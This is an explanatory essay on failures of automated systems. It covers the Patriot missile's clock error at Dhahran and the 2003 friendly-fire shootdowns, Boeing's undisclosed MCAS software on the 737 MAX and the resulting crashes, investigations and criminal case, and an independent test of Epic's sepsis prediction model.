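On 25 February 1991 a Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The attack killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriots were fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, explained the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

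The computer needed the time to predict where a target would appear next. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless repeating fraction, as one third is in decimals. The computer could keep only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, which made every tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 second. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths:

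3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 second

GAO gives the total loss but not the loss per tenth of a second. Truncating 0.1 after 23 binary places produces exactly this loss, so one of the 24 digits presumably held the sign.

The clock lost about 0.3433 second in four days. A Scud flying at Mach 5, or about 1,676 metres per second, covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives a larger shift of 687 metres, although the report's text also puts the Scud's speed at Mach 5. Dividing 687 metres by 0.3433 second gives about 2,000 metres per second, so whoever prepared the table apparently used a higher speed.

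| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at Mach 5, to the nearest 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 275 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The range gate's shift grows in direct proportion to running time at either speed. Army officials said that the radar could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more. Recordings from Israeli batteries showed a 20% shift after eight hours, which implies 50% after about 20 hours. After 100 hours the shift was five times the 50% limit.

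GAO doesn't identify where the program combined a shortened time with a more accurate one. It must have done so somewhere, because the computer was predicting movement over the short interval since the last radar detection. If the times at both ends of that interval had been too short by almost the same amount, the errors would have nearly cancelled.

The error had been harmless in the conditions engineers designed the system for. They expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the range gate for a Mach 2 aircraft would be only about nine metres off. At Dhahran the target flew two and a half times as fast, and the battery had stayed in one place with its computer running for more than four days.

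### What the Army told its crews

American commanders had portable recorders that could have revealed the drift, but decided not to attach them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders and shared the data, which showed the 20% shift. The Patriot Project Office, the Army organisation in Alabama that maintained the software, received the data on 11 February.

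Its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them better software was coming. They did not say how long was too long. According to GAO, they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

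They also had not used the Israeli data to work out the limit, which would have taken one line of arithmetic. If eight hours produce a shift of 20%, then 20 hours produce 50%. A crew that knew this figure could have solved the problem by restarting the system, which reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time.

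The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Installing a new version also required shutting down a battery for at least one or two hours.

As with the depth error of the Mark 14 torpedo, crews needed only a single number and did not have to understand the mechanism. Nobody deliberately withheld that number from them. The Project Office had the data to calculate it but had not done so.

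A restart would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might still have missed. How well Patriots performed against Scuds in 1991 was long disputed in public. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed two official Army studies and a rival analysis by two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### A good record and a crowded sky

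The Army's confidence in Patriot nevertheless grew after 1991. By Hawley's account, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. He had warned against this in a paper he wrote in 1992, and a member of the Army team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is weaker evidence than a prediction on public record, because the story comes from Hawley himself and he did not publish the paper until 2005.

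In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Eight engagements were clear successes and the ninth was a probable one. The board noted that these missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

But there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. Two were shot down, or one for every 20,500 flights. American Patriots carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether a missile symbol is real needs the 18% figure, but everyday experience reflects the rate per flight, which makes the system seem very safe.

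### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at just under 18,000 feet as the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the conclusions of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and British and American witnesses.

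The Tornado had just begun its descent when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The classification criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

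The battery interrogated the Tornado and got no response. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure. The cockpit did not display every failure of this kind, so the airmen didn't know that the IFF wasn't working and had no reason to use their procedures for flying without it.

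All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The board thought the missing code made the accident more likely, although the Tornado might not have answered it either if its IFF had lost power altogether.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training had covered threats in general but not Iraq's in particular, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

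American investigators instead emphasised the failure of the jet's transponder, the device that answers IFF signals. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed this failure for the misidentification and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought they did too little to protect friendly aircraft. It listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and its use.

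### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one. Several other pilots had to manoeuvre hard and call for help to break a Patriot radar's lock, according to the historian Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. UPI (2003) reported that Navy Lieutenant Nathan White named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

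White died on 2 April, when a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. The order was meant to give people a second look at each target.

In Hawley's account, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The Patriot's own seeker, which guided it in the last part of the flight, found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft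 instead.

Central Command's investigators were harder on the soldiers. They found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because he thinks the crews did what the Army had taught them and the error looked obvious only in hindsight.

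Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement. In its published summary, Central Command did not explain the misidentification or name the procedures the soldiers had broken. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that releasing the findings took more than 20 months. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the public summary describes the two shootdowns only briefly. The published British findings on the Tornado did more to show which changes might prevent another accident.

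### Does automation require more expert crews?

The general then in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews. The team concluded that designers had automated whatever they could without considering what this left the operators to do, and that crews then relied on the automation too much.

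Hawley argues that automation increases the expertise an operator needs, because the computer handles ordinary cases and leaves the unusual ones to the crew. To recognise a wrong classification, the crew must understand how the system classifies objects and what else could produce the same symbol. But people who mostly monitor a screen get little practice in making these judgements, and they notice problems more slowly than people who control the system directly. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", because nobody present can tell when to overrule it.

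In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article for Armed Forces Journal, Hawley distinguishes this expertise from ordinary training. Crews had learned drills by rote, and the Army's inquiry criticised their training for neglecting critical thinking. He wanted them to practise difficult cases under experienced instructors, and believed they needed several years of full-time work just to become competent. His team's evidence came from observation, and he doesn't report an experiment in which crews with more expertise shot down fewer friendly aircraft.

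Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would have had the same few moments and the same poor identification data to decide whether to overrule the computer. He blames the way the Army bought its software, which postponed most testing with operators until it was too late to change the design. Hawley makes the same criticism, so he and Ding disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have done with the existing system.

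There is strong evidence that better equipment or rules could have saved the Tornado. The British board concluded that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the classification and the launch. It also criticised the return route, which planners had drawn up without considering the Patriots' locations. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

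An expert crew might have known that a descending aircraft can resemble an anti-radiation missile, and waited a few more seconds. Ding quotes Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, who says that tests before the war had revealed this risk, but that the Army had neither corrected it nor covered it in operator training. But waiting is hard for people who think a missile is about to hit them. Better identification and narrower criteria would have protected the Tornado more reliably than a braver or more knowledgeable crew.

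The F/A-18 case is different, because IFF was probably of little use against a false track. No ballistic missile existed to answer an interrogation, and the lack of a reply would have seemed to confirm that the object was hostile. The outcome depended on whether the tactical director knew that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode. This takes a minute to learn but is harder to remember under pressure. A separate control for releasing missiles would have made the mistake much less likely, even if the director had forgotten.

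Neither case rules out Hawley's broader claim, which concerns situations nobody has anticipated. Designers can write better rules only for errors they know about. But Hawley accepts that in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who distrust the automation and insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed.

### What changed

The Air Force controlled Patriot units in the field, and after the second shootdown it withdrew their permission to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot now needed specific Air Force approval, which could come too late to intercept a ballistic missile. No Patriot fired again in that campaign, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

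The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe. Like putting the launchers on standby, it prevents automatic firing, but it also requires an operator to explicitly agree to engage a particular target. This made preparing to fire and deciding to fire separate actions. The Army also added more oversight of firing decisions and began to teach crews about incidents like those of 2003 and how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

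British commanders recommended that every aircraft complete an identification friend or foe (IFF) check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

The Army reformed its training less extensively. Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School on a trial course in which experts taught difficult cases to soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Hawley reports positive results but no figures. Units could then get additional training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Routine transfers also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing found that the increasingly complex system required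 more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

In 2017, Hawley wrote that training had not become much longer and that the Air Force still held the authority to fire. He also wrote that tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when crews met situations they had not rehearsed. He doesn't say how many, so it is unclear whether they had become rarer. In 2024, Ding concluded that the software upgrades and display changes had left the purchasing process largely unchanged.

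## The Boeing 737 MAX and a control function left out of the manual

Patriot crews knew that their computer could fire by itself, but most pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that software on their aircraft could push the nose down without a command from them. The airliner entered service in May 2017 with this software, which Boeing called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). False sensor readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

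### What MCAS did

The MAX updated the older 737 Next Generation with larger engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when this angle gets too large. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added MCAS to counter the nose-up tendency.

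MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser tilts to raise or lower the nose and stays in position until something moves it again. Pilots normally adjust it (called trimming) with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) fully in and the measured angle of attack above a threshold that depended on speed. It tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, and tilted it back once the angle fell below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds after they stopped using the switches, MCAS started again.

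This was sensible when the sensor worked, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and MCAS then stops. But if the sensor read far too high, the measured angle could stay above the threshold even as the aircraft dived. MCAS had a limit on how far each activation could move the stabiliser, but no limit on the total. If MCAS moved the stabiliser ten units each time and the pilot reversed seven, the stabiliser would be 12 units out of place after four rounds, further than a single full activation would have moved it.

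The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage. MCAS took its reading from only one of them.

### How its authority grew

Boeing originally designed MCAS for higher speeds. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it move the stabiliser further at low speed, to meet Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requirements for behaviour near a stall. This history comes mainly from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it "partisan". But much of its evidence is Boeing's own e-mails, minutes and test records, which do not depend on the staff's opinion of the company.

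After the redesign, Boeing's pilots checked in a simulator whether an unwanted activation had become more dangerous, and left its hazard rating unchanged. The company did not redo its analysis of which failures, alone or together, could cause one.

Several employees came close to identifying the problem. Some were authorised representatives, Boeing staff who checked designs on the FAA's behalf. In 2015 one of these representatives asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot's trimming on a test flight, an authorised representative raised the danger of faulty readings, but colleagues discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but conceded that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position,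 which is roughly what happened on both accident flights.

The 737 MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice. Pilots were therefore not the only people who misunderstood MCAS, although he, unlike them, could have asked how it worked.

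### Why Boeing left it out of the manual

Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new model without simulator training. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the Next Generation. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used every option. The chief project engineer described avoiding simulator training as a "design objective".

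MCAS threatened that objective because it was new. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because emphasising a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 later talked at least one airline out of simulator training, and boasted to a colleague that he had saved the company a large amount of money.

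On 30 March 2016, hours after the managers had approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign. Unlike the people who guarded the Norden bombsight, Boeing had no enemy to keep MCAS secret from.

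Boeing had a technical argument as well as a commercial motive. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command. They hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, and trim by hand. Boeing reasoned that an MCAS fault would show the same symptoms (a turning trim wheel, a heavier column and a changing flight path), so pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and stop it, whatever the cause. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that this rationale was still "valid" and that MCAS did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety".

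The argument is defensible and resembles Wood's view that prediction matters more to soldiers than explanation. Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. But the argument holds only if pilots recognise the symptom quickly.

### Four seconds or ten

FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". One test of one pilot is weak evidence about the average response, but a test pilot would not be expected to be slow. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, though the rules did not require the company to do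 so.

Boeing's formal hazard tests were also easier than a real failure. To test pilots' reactions, engineers moved the simulator's stabiliser as MCAS would have. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other warnings. On the real flights, a false angle-of-attack reading activated the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's and first officer's displays show different airspeeds and altitudes. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

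The 737 was also the only Boeing airliner family without a central alerting system that displays faults and helps pilots rank them. Such systems had been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982. The FAA had exempted the MAX after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and too expensive.

Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond promptly. A higher rating would have brought stricter requirements for the design, procedures and training. Boeing's reasoning was circular, since it relied on pilots' expected competence to justify a design and a training course that left them less able to respond.

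### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX with a refurbished one. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the new sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand sensor. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the runway and continued for the whole flight. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds.

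The crew trimmed the nose back up several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the cutout switches, which stopped the automatic trimming. When he switched the power back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. This test confirmed which system was at fault without requiring him to know what MCAS was. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and helped the crew. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

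This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's argument, since the crew used a known procedure to solve a problem they didn't understand. But an extra pilot who is not flying has time to watch and think, and an airline can't count on having one on board.

The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings and a further warning light to maintenance staff. He did not mention the stick shaker, the moving stabiliser or the cutout switches. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors might have drawn attention to the faulty part, but it did not work on this aircraft. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which left it disabled on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing had discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. The manual it gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked and omitted a control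 function that the aircraft had.

The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta as flight 610. The captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. The left sensor again read about 20 degrees too high, the stick shaker started and the displays showed conflicting readings. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again.

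The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so the automatic movements stopped. Pilots who knew this rule could have left the flaps out and returned to the airport. This crew retracted them, and over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, when they trimmed back too little. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

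Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, reported in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the faulty sensor was the only source of data for a system that Boeing had not disclosed. They also blamed inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews (2019). A properly repaired sensor or a fuller log entry might have prevented the crash, but neither would have removed the flaw from the other aircraft.

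Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one, and set off much the same warnings. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim about three seconds after the movement ended. This was about 12 seconds after it began, closer to the test pilot's time than to the four seconds in the guidance. He reversed only part of the movement. When MCAS acted again, he reversed all of the second movement but not what remained of the first.

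The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. But the nose was still trimmed too low, and the switches had disconnected the electric trim that could have raised it quickly. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs from a pilot, so someone had probably turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft began to dive. All 157 people on board died.

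The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts four MCAS activations on this flight, while the NTSB describes three movements of the stabiliser. The remaining activation probably came while the power was off, so it could not have moved the stabiliser.

### What a bulletin can achieve

The Ethiopian pilots flew four months after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. On 6 November 2018 Boeing issued a bulletin on unwanted nose-down trim caused by a faulty sensor. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that expanded the runaway stabiliser procedure. The FAA warned that repeated stabiliser movements would increase the nose-down forces, and told pilots to leave the stabiliser trim switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Neither document named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing described the system in a message to MAX customers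 on 10 November, after airlines had asked about it.

The warnings may have helped, since the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches after two activations, whereas the crew of flight 610 apparently never used them. But someone turned the power back on despite the directive's instruction to leave it off. The most likely reason is that the pilots were tired of pulling, or could no longer hold the nose up, and wanted the electric trim back.

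Pilots can read in a bulletin that the switches stop the movement and that they should trim the aircraft level before cutting the power. But reading it doesn't show them how heavy the controls become if they skip that step, or let them practise choosing the right procedure while the column shakes and the displays disagree. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, including 103 on the MAX. He had reportedly not trained on Ethiopian's MAX simulator, although the airline was one of the first to buy one. The first officer had 207 hours on 737s.

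In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. That would average one crash every two years if the fleet flew for 30 years. The estimate gave the FAA reason to want more than a bulletin, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane.

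Meanwhile, Boeing proposed that pilots would only need to read about MCAS. On 1 March 2019 the FAA replied that this might not be enough for the revised software and that Boeing was proceeding "at risk". Flight 302 crashed nine days later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave the official Ethiopian account in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), almost four years after the crash. The report left out American investigators' comments on the draft, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The NTSB objected that the bureau had paid too little attention to human performance. In a second set of comments, the NTSB (2023) disputed several of the report's findings.

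The French investigation agency, the BEA, had similar objections. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that both agencies accused the Ethiopians of ignoring or suppressing information from the aircraft's recorders. Some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance contributed even more to the accident than the design did. John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB who later worked for Airbus, complained in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the report did not explain "why the flight crew failed to take meaningful action".

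His objection is fair, though his wording is a little harsh, since the crew did find the right switches. Accepting it does not excuse Boeing. The NTSB had written in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error. To do that, designers need to know why capable pilots trimmed too little and turned the power back on, and whether the bulletin had reached them in a form they could use. They can't learn that from an investigation with little information about the crew. Blaming foreign training would not be enough either. Dan Carey, who led the union of American Airlines pilots, told Congress that it was "presumptuous" to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes.

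### The redesign, the law and the criminal case

Boeing said in 2019 that the revised MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push the nose down so hard that pilots could not overcome it with the control column. Comparing the sensors matters most. If each sensor gave a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, and the faults were independent, both would be wrong on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. A shared cause such as ice would make such double faults more common, but the other two changes limit the harm.

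The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, on condition that pilots first trained in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can act on an airliner's flight controls without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.

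The NTSB had recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a fault before assuming that pilots would respond correctly, and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had noted that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but that manufacturers did not routinely use them and the FAA did not require them to.

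The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told its regulator, the FAA. In 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the agency, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. In return Boeing agreed to pay a fine of $243.6 million and another $444.5 million for the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes.

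O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, and the company never stood trial. He said he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Some families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. A lawyer for Boeing said more than 60 other families supported the deal. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court declined to reopen the case on 31 March 2026. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. He also argued that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes.

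## A proprietary sepsis alert in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose electronic health records more than half of US hospitals use. Unlike MCAS, the model was never hidden from its users. Nurses and doctors in hundreds of American hospitals could see its alerts on their screens. But until 2021 there was hardly any public, independent evidence of how often the alerts were right.

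### From patient records to an alert

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to a severe infection gets out of control and damages its organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults die of it in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But Karandeep Singh, a physician who helped test the alert, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not".

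Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. That version used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The program recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold set by the hospital. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose six.

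This version was opaque more because it was secret than because it was complex, since a weighted sum is not hard to understand. The secrecy was only partial, as Epic said in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and the inputs, and that accuracy figures were on a website for customers. Outsiders could see little of this, and the accuracy figures came from Epic's own documents or from studies it had reported jointly with customers.

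### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported the first large independent test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019.

The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

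For every 1,000 admissions, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44. It also flagged 159 patients who did not have sepsis, so only about one in eight of the 181 flagged patients had the condition. Picking 181 patients at random would have caught 12 of the 66.

A patient's risk of sepsis was 6.6% on average, 12% after an alert and 5.4% without one. An alert was therefore a reason to look at the patient again, but the absence of one was hardly reassuring. Staff who responded to every high score would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. So many false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to the true ones as well.

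Many of the patients whom the model correctly flagged were already getting treatment. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, which is about five per 1,000 admissions and 7% of all patients with sepsis. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* gives the figure as 7% of those who had not received timely antibiotics, which understates the model's performance. About 40% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, or some 680, did not get prompt antibiotics either, so the model flagged 183 of roughly 870 such patients, or 21%.

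Epic replied that the hospital had not tuned the model to its patients and had set a low threshold, better suited to a rapid response team than to ordinary ward staff. But the hospital's threshold of six was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

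Epic's stronger objection was that the researchers had defined sepsis differently. The company had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor or nurse acted on it. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. But hospitals buy an early warning system to find patients before a doctor or nurse has acted.

### Scores that followed the doctors

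Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from information clinicians had already supplied. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and calculated the results three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
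| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

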